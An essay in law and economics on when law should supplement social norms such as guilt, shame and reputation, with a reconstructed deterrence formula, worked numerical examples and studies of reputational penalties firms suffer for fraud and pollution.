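# When Law Should Supplement Social Norms in Regulating Powerful Firms

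## How law and social norms restrain conduct

Law and social norms are two of the main ways a society keeps people from harming one another. A law comes from a public body, such as a legislature, an agency or a court, and the state enforces it, by force if necessary. A social norm is a rule of conduct that does not originate with the state or depend on it for enforcement. People follow it because breaking it would trouble their conscience, or because others would think less of them or stop dealing with them. Many rules, such as the rule against stealing, are both laws and norms.

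Police, courts and prisons are much more expensive than social disapproval, so economists and legal theorists have asked when a society should add law to its norms. They usually answer that it should when a wrongdoer could gain a lot and everyone else could lose a lot. That may be true of large firms, including the companies now building advanced AI. Judging this answer requires understanding how laws and norms each affect a person who is tempted to break them.

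### Law, norms and morality

*Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (Posner and Rasmusen 1999) defines a norm as a rule independent of government. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, and Eric Rasmusen, then an economist at Indiana University, both worked in law and economics, which studies legal rules through the incentives they create. Their examples of norms include grammar, table manners, country club regulations and standard business practice.

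In *Norms in Law and Economics*, McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) define a norm more narrowly, as regular behaviour that people also believe to be right. They call a regularity without such a belief a convention. Driving on the right can start as a convention, since a driver on the left endangers himself. Once everyone expects it, people come to think a driver on the left is immoral as well as foolish, and the convention becomes a norm. The wider definition is more useful for the conduct of firms, because a dishonest customer loses a supplier whether the supplier acts on principle or out of self-interest.

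"Morality" also needs defining. In *The Elements of Politics* (1891), Sidgwick distinguished ideal morality, the true moral code, from positive morality, the rules of duty that public opinion supports in a given age and country. Law and economics deals mostly with positive morality and treats it as another set of incentives. In *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, for example, Shavell (2001) argues that bad acts may bring guilt and disapproval, that good acts bring virtuous feelings and praise, and that the control these exert depends on their size and likelihood. On this view, morality and social norms are hard to tell apart because the same feelings and onlookers enforce both. *Declining Moral Standards and the Role of Law* makes this overlap explicit by adopting the legal economist Robert Cooter's definition of law as an obligation backed by a state sanction and morality as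 an obligation backed by a social one.

A rule can restrain people strongly without being a good rule. Duelling was once a norm among men of honour, as the vendetta was in Corsica. Posner and Rasmusen say that norms, like laws, can be bad.

A moral sanction here means what a person or firm suffers for breaking a norm, either internally (guilt) or externally (others' disapproval or refusal to deal with them). A legal sanction is a penalty that the state or its courts impose, such as damages, a fine, a ban or imprisonment.

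### Why a penalty has to be likely as well as large

A man who has drunk too much at a bar can save a taxi fare of, say, $30 by driving himself home, and that saving is his private gain. He has some reason to worry about injuring himself, but less reason to worry about hitting a pedestrian, because that loss would fall on somebody else. Economists call a loss that falls on people who are not party to the action an externality. The social harm is the whole loss that his conduct causes to everyone else. Posner and Rasmusen explain drunk driving partly by arguing that drunk drivers know they may hurt themselves but neglect the harm to others.

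A penalty can make the driver take some of that missing cost into account. If the prospect of the penalty keeps him from driving, the effect is called deterrence. It depends on the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability that he will suffer it. If the fine is $1,000 and the police stop one drunk driver in fifty, the expected sanction is $20, and a man who gains $30 by driving and cares only about money still comes out $10 ahead. To deter him, the state can raise the fine above $1,500 or put more patrols on the road.

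Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, had argued by 1789 that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe lawmakers must make it. He did so in a chapter called *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, though he thought the calculation was little better than guesswork. Offenders under strong temptation tend to ignore the chance of detection, and society then suffers the full harm of both the offence and the punishment.

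The same calculation applies to moral sanctions. Neighbours' contempt does not deter a driver who is sure they will never find out.

### Six sanctions for breaking a norm

Posner and Rasmusen sort the penalties for breaking a norm into six types and imagine a drunk driver who incurs all six when he crashes into a bus and kills a child.

| Sanction | The drunk driver's case | Who imposes it | Who pays for it | What information it needs |
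|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | He has wrecked his car | Nobody; the act carries its own penalty | Nobody but the violator | None |
| Guilt | He feels guilty | The violator himself | Parents and teachers, beforehand | None beyond his own knowledge |
| Shame | He knows that his neighbours look down on him | Other people, through their opinion of him | Parents and teachers, beforehand; onlookers need do nothing | Others usually have to learn of the act |
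| Informational | His employer discovers that he is an alcoholic | Anyone who might deal with him | Nobody; the enforcer gains by avoiding a bad partner | Partners must learn of the act and what it reveals |
| Bilateral costly | The child's parents condemn him | One person (or family) whom the norm picks out | That person | Only the punisher has to know |
| Multilateral costly | The whole community ostracises him | Many people | Each of them, a little | Many people have to know |

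The automatic sanction takes the fewest resources to impose. It is also the least complete, because it reflects only the harm violators do to themselves and does not reduce the harm they do to others.

Guilt is valuable because it can deter misconduct that nobody would detect, but someone has to instil it first. Posner and Rasmusen use a simple game to show why parents would do so. A job is worth 40 to their daughter, and her work is worth 50 to the employer, who gains 10 if she is honest. She could also steal 30 without any risk of detection, in which case he loses 20. An employer who expects theft will not hire her, and she gets nothing. If her parents raise her to feel guilt that outweighs the 30 she could steal, she will not steal. The employer can judge her upbringing from her school record, references and bearing, so he hires her, and she earns her 40 without ever feeling the guilt.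 The argument depends on the employer's ability to judge her upbringing, because a conscience helps someone get hired only if other people can tell that she has one.

Shame is less dependable than guilt because it usually works only if others find out. Posner and Rasmusen remark that parents may therefore have more reason to instil shame than guilt, since breaking norms without getting caught best serves the child's self-interest. Shame also fails against someone who attributes criticism to ignorance, malice or envy and expects no further harm from the critics.

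Informational sanctions require no public spirit from the enforcer. A person who breaks a norm reveals something about himself, and those who learn of it avoid him to protect themselves. The penalty can seem disproportionate, as when a trader loses his customers over a trivial lapse. Posner and Rasmusen defend even such penalties because the customers learn something true about the trader, which is a benefit apart from any deterrence.

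When punishing a violator is a burden, people need a reason to do it. A bilateral sanction requires only one informed person, but that person must be willing to act. In Corsica, a second norm supplied the motive, because the community ostracised any man who failed to avenge an injury. Multilateral sanctions spread the burden across more people, but each is tempted to leave the punishing to others. Shunning works among the Amish because they live in an isolated community that is hard to leave. A dirty look is a milder sanction that takes very little effort and is surprisingly effective even between strangers, but only when the violator had little to gain from the violation.

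### Holmes's bad man

Posner and Rasmusen describe people who do not respond to most social sanctions. Some lack guilt and shame, some have no reputation to lose, and some do not mind ostracism because nobody was offering them worthwhile dealings anyway. The law can still take their money or imprison them.

*The Path of the Law*, an 1897 address by Oliver Wendell Holmes, argues that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a "bad man" would. Holmes was then a judge in Massachusetts and later sat on the US Supreme Court. His bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules, but he has as much reason as a good man to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he wants to know what the courts will in fact do. To him, a fine for doing something is no different from a tax of the same amount on doing it. Holmes said this was not cynicism, and he called the law "the witness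 and external deposit of our moral life." He used the bad man to separate what the law requires from what morality requires.

McAdams and Rasmusen observe that the bad man is the "economic man" of the textbooks, and that he is not typical, because most people care about ethical rules or about others who do. They conclude that law becomes relevant only where neither self-interest nor social norms give people adequate reason to behave well, and that it just adds expense where either is enough.

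The claim is a persuasive guide to where law is worth having, but it is harder to apply than it looks because norms and laws do not operate separately. Posner and Rasmusen report the common view that norms do more than laws to deter theft, but they doubt whether those norms would long survive if the state repealed the laws. They think some would, since commercial norms existed before any court enforced them. Still, good behaviour where both a law and a norm apply is weak evidence that the norm would be enough without the law. Posner and Rasmusen also argue that laws are useful because the sanctions for breaking norms are often too weak to deter everyone, and because norms form too slowly to supply all the rules a society needs.

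### From Bentham to the 1990s

In another chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham listed four sources of the pain and pleasure that give rules their force, and illustrated them with a man who loses his goods in a fire. The loss is a physical sanction if he forgot to put out his candle, a political one if a magistrate sentenced him to it, a moral one if his neighbours withheld their help because they disliked his character, and a religious one if God was punishing him. Bentham used "moral" to mean public opinion, a usage John Stuart Mill later criticised (Harrison, 2001). The physical and moral sanctions are forerunners of the automatic and multilateral ones, though Bentham did not list guilt separately. He warned lawmakers that the moral and religious sanctions would always work either for or against them.

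Bentham also asked where law should stop. In *Principles of Legislation*, he wrote that legislation has "the same centre with morals, but not the same circumference" (quoted in First Things, *Bentham on Law and Morality*, 2010). The acts that morals cover and law does not are mainly harmful ones that would do more harm to punish. Some are too hard to detect. To stamp out drunkenness by law, for instance, the state would have to collect evidence inside every household, which would cause far more misery than the drinking. Others, such as rudeness and ingratitude, are so hard to define that a law against them would catch innocent people. Bentham thought that duties to oneself had the least need of law and that the duty not to injure others had the most. He doubted that punishing a man for injuring his neighbour was ever inexpedient, whereas a later view holds that even harmful acts may be too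 trivial for a trial.

A century later Sidgwick argued that law tends to be far more definite and consistent than positive morality, because morality has no judge to settle doubts about what the accepted rule is. He thought public opinion was valuable to a government as a support and supplement, but dangerous when opposed to it. In his *Methods of Ethics* he added that lawmakers run a risk when they forbid what most people tolerate, but that legislation within that limit is a very effective way to change opinion.

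Economists then neglected the subject for a long time. Stewart Macaulay published a sociological study of business dealings outside contract in 1963, and George Akerlof developed economic theories of social custom in 1976 and 1980. The field grew quickly after Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991), which found that ranchers settled disputes over stray cattle and boundary fences by their own norms instead of going to court. In 1992, Lisa Bernstein described a similar private order among diamond traders. McAdams and Rasmusen count at least six law review symposium issues on norms.

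In *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996), the legal scholar Eric Posner argued that even close-knit groups are likely, under a variety of plausible conditions, to have norms that waste some of the gains from cooperation, and that legislatures and courts often make better rules. Shavell's 2001 article shifted the question to which conduct should be left to morality alone, which to law alone, and which to both. He tentatively suggested that existing practice roughly matches the best division.

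For powerful firms, the division between law and social norms depends on three questions. The first is when norms are enough on their own. The second is when a firm escapes them, given that a company has no conscience and its customers may never learn what it did. The third is what changes when the actor is an AI system that acts with little human direction.

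## The two conditions: large private gain and large social harm

In *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, which he circulated in 2001 and published in 2002, Shavell argued that law should supplement morality when people have a lot to gain from undesirable conduct and the conduct does a lot of social harm. Large gains matter because guilt and disapproval often will not outweigh them. The harm must also be large enough to justify the expense of law.

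In 1999, Posner and Rasmusen came close to the rule that law should supplement norms when private gain and social harm are both large. They said that norms compare best with law where single violations are too trivial, or guilt too hard to prove, to justify trials and prisons. They also remarked that dirty looks work only on someone who had little to gain, which supplies the condition about private gain, but they did not combine the two conditions.

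It is uncertain whether Posner had already stated the two conditions on his own. If he did, it was most likely in *Social Norms and the Law*, a five-page article in the *American Economic Review* (Posner 1997). He and Rasmusen cited the article two years later, but for a different point, that intellectual education weakens norms by showing students the alternatives. The explicit pair of conditions is therefore best credited to Shavell.

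### How law and morality compare

Shavell treats law and morality as two ways of doing the same job, and asks what each costs society and how well each works.

A legislature can establish a rule for everyone by passing a statute once, but parents and teachers have to instil a moral rule child by child. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) call this process inculcation in *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments*, which presents a mathematical model of the best possible moral system. Norms are also public goods, meaning that people who did nothing to create or enforce a norm still benefit from it, and Posner and Rasmusen point out that no politician or party can claim credit for one. Few people therefore have much reason to start a norm. Where a moral rule already exists, earlier generations have done much of the work of establishing it, so law's advantage in establishing rules is greatest for conduct so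 new that nobody grew up with a rule about it.

Law is also more flexible. Legislators can write a speed limit with an exception for ambulances and change the number next year, but a moral code that detailed would be impossible to teach a child. Kaplow and Shavell capture this in their model by assuming that people attach the same guilt to a whole group of acts, such as all lies. As a result, guilt is too weak to deter some harmful lies, it deters some useful ones, and some people who tell useful lies feel guilty anyway.

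The state can change a rule quickly as well as in fine detail. In 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. This could never have happened through custom, which changes gradually, because a gradual switch would have been a disaster. Posner and Rasmusen contrast such cases with norms that outlive their usefulness, such as the "coolness" of smoking.

Legal sanctions can also be more severe than guilt. A court can take most of what a person owns and then send him to prison. A person can feel only so much guilt, and Kaplow and Shavell treat that capacity as a scarce resource because nobody can feel extremely guilty all the time.

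Moral sanctions are more likely to take effect than legal ones. Anyone with a conscience will feel guilt, whereas a fine requires somebody to detect the act and prove it. This difference can matter more than the size of the sanction. If guilt would trouble a drunk driver as much as losing $25, it would influence him more than a 2 percent chance of paying a $1,000 fine, which has an expected cost of only $20.

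Law and norms differ partly in what their enforcers know. Police and judges have to reconstruct what happened, while friends and colleagues often saw it, and the wrongdoer knows even his own motives. But people who punish informally make mistakes and have no procedure for correcting them. Posner and Rasmusen think society can mostly tolerate these mistakes because the sanctions for breaking norms are usually mild. When the sanctions are severe, as when gossip ruins someone's business, defamation law gives the victim a public hearing.

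Enforcement also has costs, both in finding violators and in the penalties themselves. Law needs police and courts to find and convict people, while guilt needs no one to enforce it. A fine moves money from one party to another and wastes little of it, but prison uses up guards' wages and prisoners' working years. Kaplow and Shavell count guilt as a loss to society because the person who feels it is worse off. But someone deterred by the prospect of guilt never feels it, so this loss arises only when guilt fails to deter.

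The case for law is stronger where gains are large, because guilt may deter few people there. If most people would commit an act however guilty it made them feel, instilling the guilt would make them miserable and prevent little harm. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a good moral system would not use guilt in such cases. In the published version of their paper, Kaplow and Shavell (2007) say that guilt is best used where it can deter most of the harmful acts, and that virtue, the good feeling that comes from behaving well, is best used where only a few people will behave well at all. Their example of the latter is rescue at great personal risk. We admire someone who runs into a burning house without condemning the people who stay outside. Praise of that kind is little use for controlling a whole industry because it changes the behaviour of only a few.

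### Three domains

Shavell uses this comparison to divide conduct between law and morality, and he leaves most of everyday social life to morality alone. Somebody who breaks a lunch engagement for a better invitation gains a slightly nicer lunch, while his friend loses an hour. The friend knows what happened and can stop inviting him. A court would have to establish what they agreed, whether the excuse was genuine and what an hour of waiting is worth, at a cost far above the harm. Moral sanctions are large enough here because the gain is so small, and when they fail, little harm results.

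Both law and morality should apply to the serious wrongs that make up most of criminal law and much of the law of accidents and contracts. A robber may gain thousands of dollars in a few minutes. Most people would not rob anyone even if they were sure they would not be caught, so morality prevents many robberies and saves the state the expense of watching everybody. But the gain is large enough to tempt some people despite their scruples, others have no scruples, and each robbery does serious harm. Law is worth its cost because morality fails to stop these people. Business offers many gains of this size, and Shavell thought moral sanctions had less effect on firms than on individuals.

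Law is used alone mainly for technical regulation. Suppose fishing boats must use nets with a mesh of at least ten centimetres, so that young fish can escape. A captain with a nine-centimetre net is unlikely to feel guilty, and his neighbours could not tell by looking. Yet if every boat used one, the fishery might collapse. It is much easier for an agency to set the minimum, measure the nets and revise the rule when the stock recovers than for parents to raise their children to feel ashamed of nine-centimetre nets. Such conduct can meet both of Shavell's conditions, but unlike robbery, it carries almost no moral sanction for law to supplement.

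The boundary between these domains can move. Dumping waste in a river was once normal practice for factories, but many people now regard it as wrong as well as illegal.

### The argument as a formula

Shavell makes this argument in words, so the formula below is a reconstruction. It borrows from the model of guilt that he developed with Kaplow. In that model, each possible act brings the actor some benefit and does some harm to others, and the actor goes ahead if the benefit exceeds the guilt. Kaplow and Shavell count the actor's benefit as part of social welfare, so an act is undesirable only if its harm exceeds its benefit.

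Let *b* be the private gain from an act, and let *f*(*b*) describe how that gain varies across the people or firms who could commit it. Each act does social harm *h*. A violator suffers a moral sanction *m* and, if there is a law, an expected legal sanction *s*. Running the law costs *c* for each potential violator. Norms alone stop everybody whose gain is below *m*. Norms and law together stop everybody whose gain is below *m* + *s*. What law adds is therefore the group in between, and preventing each of their acts saves society the harm but loses the gain. Law is worth adding when

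$$\int_{m}^{m+s} (h-b)\,f(b)\,db > c$$

Suppose 1,000 firms could gain from a harmful practice, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 100. The moral sanction is 60, and law would add an expected sanction of 30 at a total cost of 50,000, or 50 per firm. Norms alone deter the 600 firms that would gain less than 60. Law would deter another 300, whose gains lie between 60 and 90, and the remaining 100 would still engage in the practice.

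The 300 firms would have gained 75 each on average. If each act does harm of 80, preventing it saves society 5, or 1,500 in total, which is far too little to justify spending 50,000 on law. A third of the prevented acts would even have done more good than harm, because those firms stood to gain over 80. If each act does harm of 1,000, society saves 925 per act, or 277,500 in total, which is more than five times the cost of law. The break-even point is a harm of about 242 per act.

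If firms' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 10,000, a moral sanction of 60 deters 6 firms out of 1,000. Adding an expected legal sanction of 30 raises that to 9. If each act causes harm of 1,000, deterring the 3 additional firms would save 2,775 after subtracting their lost gains, but the law would cost 50,000.

Large gains therefore make a weak law ineffective, just as they do norms. They are a reason to use law only if the legal sanction can increase with them. Suppose each act does harm of 20,000, so that no gain in the range could justify it. The benefit of an expected legal sanction of 30 barely exceeds its cost, and 991 firms still go ahead. An expected legal sanction of 9,940 brings the total expected sanction to 10,000 and deters practically all of them.

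| Range of gains | Harm per act | Expected legal sanction | Firms that norms deter | Further firms that law deters | Benefit of law, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 80 | 30 | 600 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0 to 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 600 | 300 | 277,500 |
| 0 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 2,775 |
| 0 to 10,000 | 20,000 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 59,775 |
| 0 to 10,000 | 20,000 | 9,940 | 6 | 994 | 14,880,180 |

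A sanction of that size would surely cost more than 50,000 to administer, since firms would spend heavily on fighting it. But even at 5 million, the law would be well worth the expense.

For the original 1,000 firms, leaving out the wrongdoers' gains doesn't change whether the law is worthwhile at either level of harm. Some readers will object to counting those gains at all, because they see no reason for society to be sorry that a thief missed his chance. If only the harm counts, preventing 300 acts is worth 24,000 when each does harm of 80, which is still less than the law costs, and 300,000 when each does harm of 1,000, which is more. The two ways of counting disagree only when the harm per act is between about 167 and 242.

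Counting managers' guilt does not change the result either. If the moral sanction of 60 is pure guilt, law also spares the managers of 300 firms that guilt, which adds 18,000 to the benefit. The total is then 19,500 with the small harm, still below 50,000, and 295,500 with the large harm, still above it.

### When only one condition holds

Suppose the gain is large and the harm small. A haulage company saves 5,000 by sending its lorries past a village at midday, and the noise costs the villagers 80. If 1,000 companies stand to gain anything up to 10,000 in this way, norms will stop hardly any of them. A law strict enough to stop them all would save the villagers 79,520 and cost the companies nearly 5 million. Whether such a law is worthwhile now depends on whether private gains count, which hardly mattered earlier. Kaplow and Shavell count them, so on their view most of these acts are not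 undesirable, and law should leave them alone or at most charge for the noise. A lawmaker who refused to count the companies' savings would favour the strict law, since 79,520 is more than the 50,000 that the law costs.

When the private gain is small and the social harm is large, whether law should supplement norms depends on how many people the norms fail to deter. Someone who drops a lit cigarette in a dry forest saves a few seconds and may burn down a town. If no one gains more than 50 from doing this and everyone faces a moral sanction of 60, norms deter everyone and law adds no further deterrence, however large the harm.

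But the norm does not restrain everyone. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 actors, like Holmes's bad man, ignore it, and their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 50. An expected legal sanction of 30 would deter 6 of them, whose gains average 15. If each act causes harm of 1,000, deterring them has a net benefit of 5,910, so a law costing 50,000 is not worthwhile. If each act causes harm of 10,000, the net benefit is 59,910, and the law is worthwhile even though it deters only 6 people.

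Social harm is therefore the more important of Shavell's two conditions. A large enough harm can justify law even where almost everyone has little to gain, if a few people ignore the norm and the law can reach them. A large private gain is not enough by itself to justify law, and it counts against law if it is a real benefit to society.

### How far to trust the theory

Shavell rightly offers his judgments about the costs of law and morality as conjectures. Nobody has a figure for what it costs to instil honesty in a population, or for how much guilt a typical manager would feel about a given fraud. Kaplow and Shavell call their model "preliminary and speculative in important respects" and say that its assumptions about the limits of guilt do not rest on firm knowledge. Later scholars have done little to fill the gap. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (Hemel 2025) still names Shavell's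 article as one of two notable exceptions in a literature that has mostly ignored these emotions. The numbers in the example above are invented, and for most real conduct we can only guess at *m*.

The theory also needs an agreed measure of social welfare, which means deciding, for example, whether to count the hauliers' savings. A similar question is whether courts should make injurers pay less if they come to care about the people they hurt, since they already suffer for what they did. Gilbert and Hayashi (2021), in *Good Laws?*, find that the answer depends on whether the lawmaker counts such feelings as part of welfare, which is a moral choice that economics cannot make. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Welfare Economics, Morality and the Law*, separates describing people's moral notions from prescribing what they should do, and concedes that no position on morality is free from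 difficulty. Disagreement about the measure matters less when conduct does harm on a very large scale, because any plausible measure counts mass death or financial collapse as a large loss.

Shavell tentatively finds that existing practice roughly matches the best division between law and norms, but this supports the theory less than it may seem to. If nobody can measure the costs independently, a defender of the theory can explain almost any law by supposing that the harm is large, and almost any gap in the law by supposing that norms are working. For example, a passer-by who lets a child drown in a shallow pond commits a crime in France and Germany, but most American states impose no general duty to help. In each place, the passer-by gains only dry clothes by not helping, and the social harm is the same. Both practices could be optimal if American norms were stronger or American courts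 more expensive, but a defender would need evidence of that.

The formula also simplifies by holding *m* fixed when *s* is added. After experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) concluded in *Law and Norms* that laws can change social norms. The benefit of a law may therefore be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

None of these objections undermines the basic logic. A sanction smaller than the gain will not deter a person who responds only to incentives, and an expensive remedy for a trivial harm is a waste. The theory is most reliable when the harm is so large or so small that no reasonable estimate of the other quantities would reverse the conclusion. In intermediate cases, lawmakers can use the theory to identify what they need to find out.

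### When the norm itself is the problem

The norms discussed so far have been too weak. Norms can also encourage harm, as the norm of duelling did, by making people disapprove of anyone who refuses to do it. Similarly, when members of a trade shun anyone who sells below the agreed price, their customers pay more.

Law then has to overcome the norm before it can do anything else. Suppose a man puts the danger of a duel at 10 but would lose 50 in honour by refusing, so he fights. To stop him, the state must threaten an expected sanction of more than 40. The threat may backfire, as Posner and Rasmusen explain, because a man who fights in spite of the law gives even better proof of his courage. If that raises the loss from refusing to 80, the state must threaten more than 70.

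They suggest two better methods. The state can make the norm less useful, for instance by giving people an effective legal remedy for deliberate injuries, so that they have less need of a reputation for revenge. Or it can choose a penalty that the violator minds. A fine may not deter a duellist, just as it does not deter a pauper who cannot pay it. But if the law bars duellists from public office, which a man of honour has a duty to hold, duelling becomes dishonourable.

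Before attacking a bad norm, lawmakers also need to know whether it prevents some harm that the law cannot yet prevent. Vengeance, for example, was a crude way of deterring crime, but for a long time there was no other. Posner and Rasmusen argue that if the norm of vengeance had collapsed suddenly, before police and courts could replace it, the result would have been anarchy.

Eric Posner makes the strongest case for legal intervention. In *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms*, he argues that legislatures and courts can help correct the deficiencies of group norms. In his later book *Law and Social Norms* (2000), he describes some norms as odious and says law has a critical part in undermining them. But he also calls regulating norms a delicate task and thinks norms are not yet understood well enough to guide judges and lawmakers.

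Legal intervention is sometimes unnecessary. Robert Cooter studied tribal norms in New Guinea that had allowed a local leader, the "big man", to sell off property. This power became harmful once an active land market developed, and the norm changed fairly quickly. Posner and Rasmusen cite the case as an exception, since they expect most norms to change slowly unless the government acts.

A law that conflicts with common practice is also harder to enforce. The police depend on private citizens to report crimes, and people who break a law themselves are reluctant to report others for breaking it. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, argue that widespread law-breaking therefore reduces reporting, which leads to still more law-breaking. They recommend imposing such laws gradually. If most people already respect the first limit, many will be willing to report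 those who don't, and the state can tighten the limit as behaviour changes.

People also disagree about which norms are bad. Posner and Rasmusen admit that duelling is an easy example because nobody now defends it. In most current disputes, a government that tries to eliminate a bad norm will be taking one interest group's side against another's. They conclude that the government may most often do best to stay out, and that when it does intervene, supplementing the sanctions behind norms is likely to be less intrusive than many other kinds of regulation.

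## Why guilt, shame and reputation weaken in large firms

Someone who breaks a lunch engagement acts alone, feels the guilt and takes the blame, but this is rarely true of misconduct in a firm. Firms can also gain far more from misconduct than individuals can, and Shavell gave several reasons to think that moral sanctions restrain firms less.

A company has no feelings, so guilt can influence it only through the people who work there, and they usually make decisions together. Suppose a chemicals company could save money by venting its fumes at night. An engineer suggests it, a plant manager agrees, a finance director records the saving, and the board never asks why costs fell. Each did only part of it and can tell himself that it would have happened without him. Loyalty also competes with conscience. An engineer who would never burn rubbish in his own garden may still suggest venting the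 fumes, because he sees his colleagues every day and knows that their jobs depend on the plant, but will never meet the people who live downwind.

Shame is also weaker, because outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. People downwind of a factory can smell the fumes, but they don't know which engineer or plant manager was responsible, so they have nobody to shun.

Sharing a decision weakens the restraint of guilt when it reduces each person's guilt proportionally more than their gain. A person who would gain 30 from an act and feel guilt of 35 holds back, and so do ten people who would each gain 3 and feel guilt of 3.5. Guilt restrains the ten less if each feels less than a tenth of it because the other nine agreed. It also restrains managers less in larger firms, because the total gain grows with the business but a manager's capacity for guilt does not. The manager's own share of the gain may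 be small, but the firm can pay a bonus large enough to outweigh the guilt.

On the other hand, Shavell also noted that the public may punish a firm as if it were a person. People say that a company lied or poisoned a river, and they can stop buying from it without knowing the name of anyone who works there. If they do this often enough, a firm's reputation could make up for its lack of a conscience.

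### The hiring game with a larger prize

Posner and Rasmusen's game about a daughter and her employer can illustrate why a larger gain takes more guilt to deter. Her job is worth 40 and she could steal 30 undetected, so she is honest only if her guilt exceeds 30. Paying her more would not help, because she keeps her wages whether she steals or not.

The prize in the original game is always 30. The table extends the game by letting the prize grow and giving the daughter a guilt of 35.

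| What she could steal | Her payoff if honest | Her payoff if she steals | Employer's payoff if she steals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 35 | −20 | She would be honest, so he hires her |
| 40 | 40 | 45 | −30 | She would steal, so he does not |
| 300 | 40 | 305 | −290 | She would steal, so he does not |
| 3,000 | 40 | 3,005 | −2,990 | She would steal, so he does not |

Her upbringing is the same in every row. She is honest enough to work a till but not to run a treasury.

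Someone may feel guiltier about stealing 3,000 than about stealing 30. Posner and Rasmusen expect sensible parents to grade guilt in this way, so that a child feels worse about shoplifting than about not brushing her teeth. But guilt would have to grow in proportion to the amount stolen, and a person who already feels quite guilty about stealing 30 cannot feel a hundred times as guilty about stealing 3,000.

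The threat of dismissal helps a little. If she has an even chance of being caught and losing a job worth 40, her expected loss is 20, and she will stay honest as long as the prize is below 55. Even if dismissal were certain, it would deter her only when the prize was below 75. For larger prizes the employer needs other controls, such as audits, a second signature on every cheque or the threat of prosecution. He has good reason to pay for them because his own money is at risk.

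An employer has no reason to prefer a worker who feels more guilt when the victims of her dishonesty are strangers. Suppose a dishonest act brings the employer 30 at the expense of people outside the firm. A worker with a guilt of 35 would want a bonus of more than 35, which exceeds the employer's gain, so she would stay honest and leave him with only the 10 he makes from her ordinary work. A worker with a guilt of 5 would do it for a bonus of 6, leaving him with 34 including the same 10. An employer who can observe guilt therefore prefers the worker with less of it, and parents who want their daughter to get the job have a reason not to instil it.

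This reversal has a limit, because an employer may worry that someone who cheats strangers will cheat him too. Posner and Rasmusen point out that a violation can reveal a trait only distantly related to it, as when employers expect a man arrested for assault to work less hard. But plenty of people who are careless with strangers are scrupulous with their colleagues, and a firm that can recognise them has little to fear.

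### What fraud costs a firm

Economists estimate how much a bad reputation costs a company by measuring how far its share price falls, compared with the rest of the market, when news of misconduct comes out. Part of the fall reflects the fines and damages that investors expect the firm to pay. In a case of false accounting, another part corrects a price that was too high. Economists attribute the rest to reputation, meaning the future profit that the firm will lose because customers buy less and suppliers and lenders demand better terms.

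Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to financial misreporting, including fraud. They collected all 585 enforcement actions that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice began against firms for such misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Shares fell by 38 percent on average for the 384 firms with enough data to break down the loss. About a quarter of that loss corrected the inflated price, 9 percent reflected legal penalties, and the remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, at over 7.5 times the legal penalties.

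For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08, of which only $0.36 was for legal penalties. Reputational losses were greater for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, the informal promises that customers and suppliers have to take on trust. This fits an informational sanction, in which customers leave to protect themselves.

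Whether such losses deter fraud depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose shareholders keep the extra dollar if nobody discovers the fraud. On the averages above, fraud stops paying once the chance of discovery exceeds about 25 percent. If legal penalties were the only additional loss, the chance would have to exceed about 74 percent. Nobody knows the true figure. There were about 40 percent as many enforcement actions as firms that corrected their published accounts, or 80 percent as many if half of those corrections were innocent and are excluded. Karpoff and colleagues call these estimates very rough, and their sample contains only firms that the authorities caught.

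The calculation also treats the firm as one person, which is the assumption in doubt. Shareholders bear the loss when the share price falls, but managers falsify the accounts, and a manager may have collected his bonus and left by the time anyone notices. It is unclear how much the reputations of the people in charge suffer. Karpoff and colleagues cite Fich and Shivdasani (2006), who concluded that outside directors of firms sued for fraud lose seats on other boards, but also Helland (2006) and Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999), who found little evidence that directors' reputations suffer.

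Law can help identify whom to blame. In the 585 cases, the authorities named 2,381 individuals, or about four for each firm. An investigator can demand documents and question witnesses to learn who approved a false entry, which no customer can do. Lost reputation cost these firms far more than legal penalties did, but that loss depended partly on law. Federal law required the firms to keep accurate books, and the SEC could prosecute them without proving intent. Without those rules, investors would have had less to react to.

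### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Customers have a selfish reason to avoid a firm that cheats its customers, but not one that pollutes a river they never visit, since its products are as good as before. If reputation works mainly through self-interest, firms should suffer much less reputational damage for harming outsiders than for cheating customers.

Pollution cases support this prediction. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental laws, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. They concluded that law rather than reputation disciplines polluters.

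Mirova, an asset manager, summarises the article in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The economists studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with data on fines or damages for 148 of them. The first report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69 percent on average. After leaving out cases that first came to light at settlement, the economists could attribute about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but even that portion was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall in the share price depended on the size of the eventual fine or damages, not on the type of harm. Investors seem to have viewed pollution as Holmes's bad man would, in terms of what the courts would make the firm pay.

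Mirova also cautions that the cases came from one newspaper, which would have favoured newsworthy ones, and that the sample ended before social media and before many investors took an interest in the environment. Either development might have made polluters' reputations more valuable. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with more recent data and still found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier study. Legal penalties, the main sanction, had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' market value.

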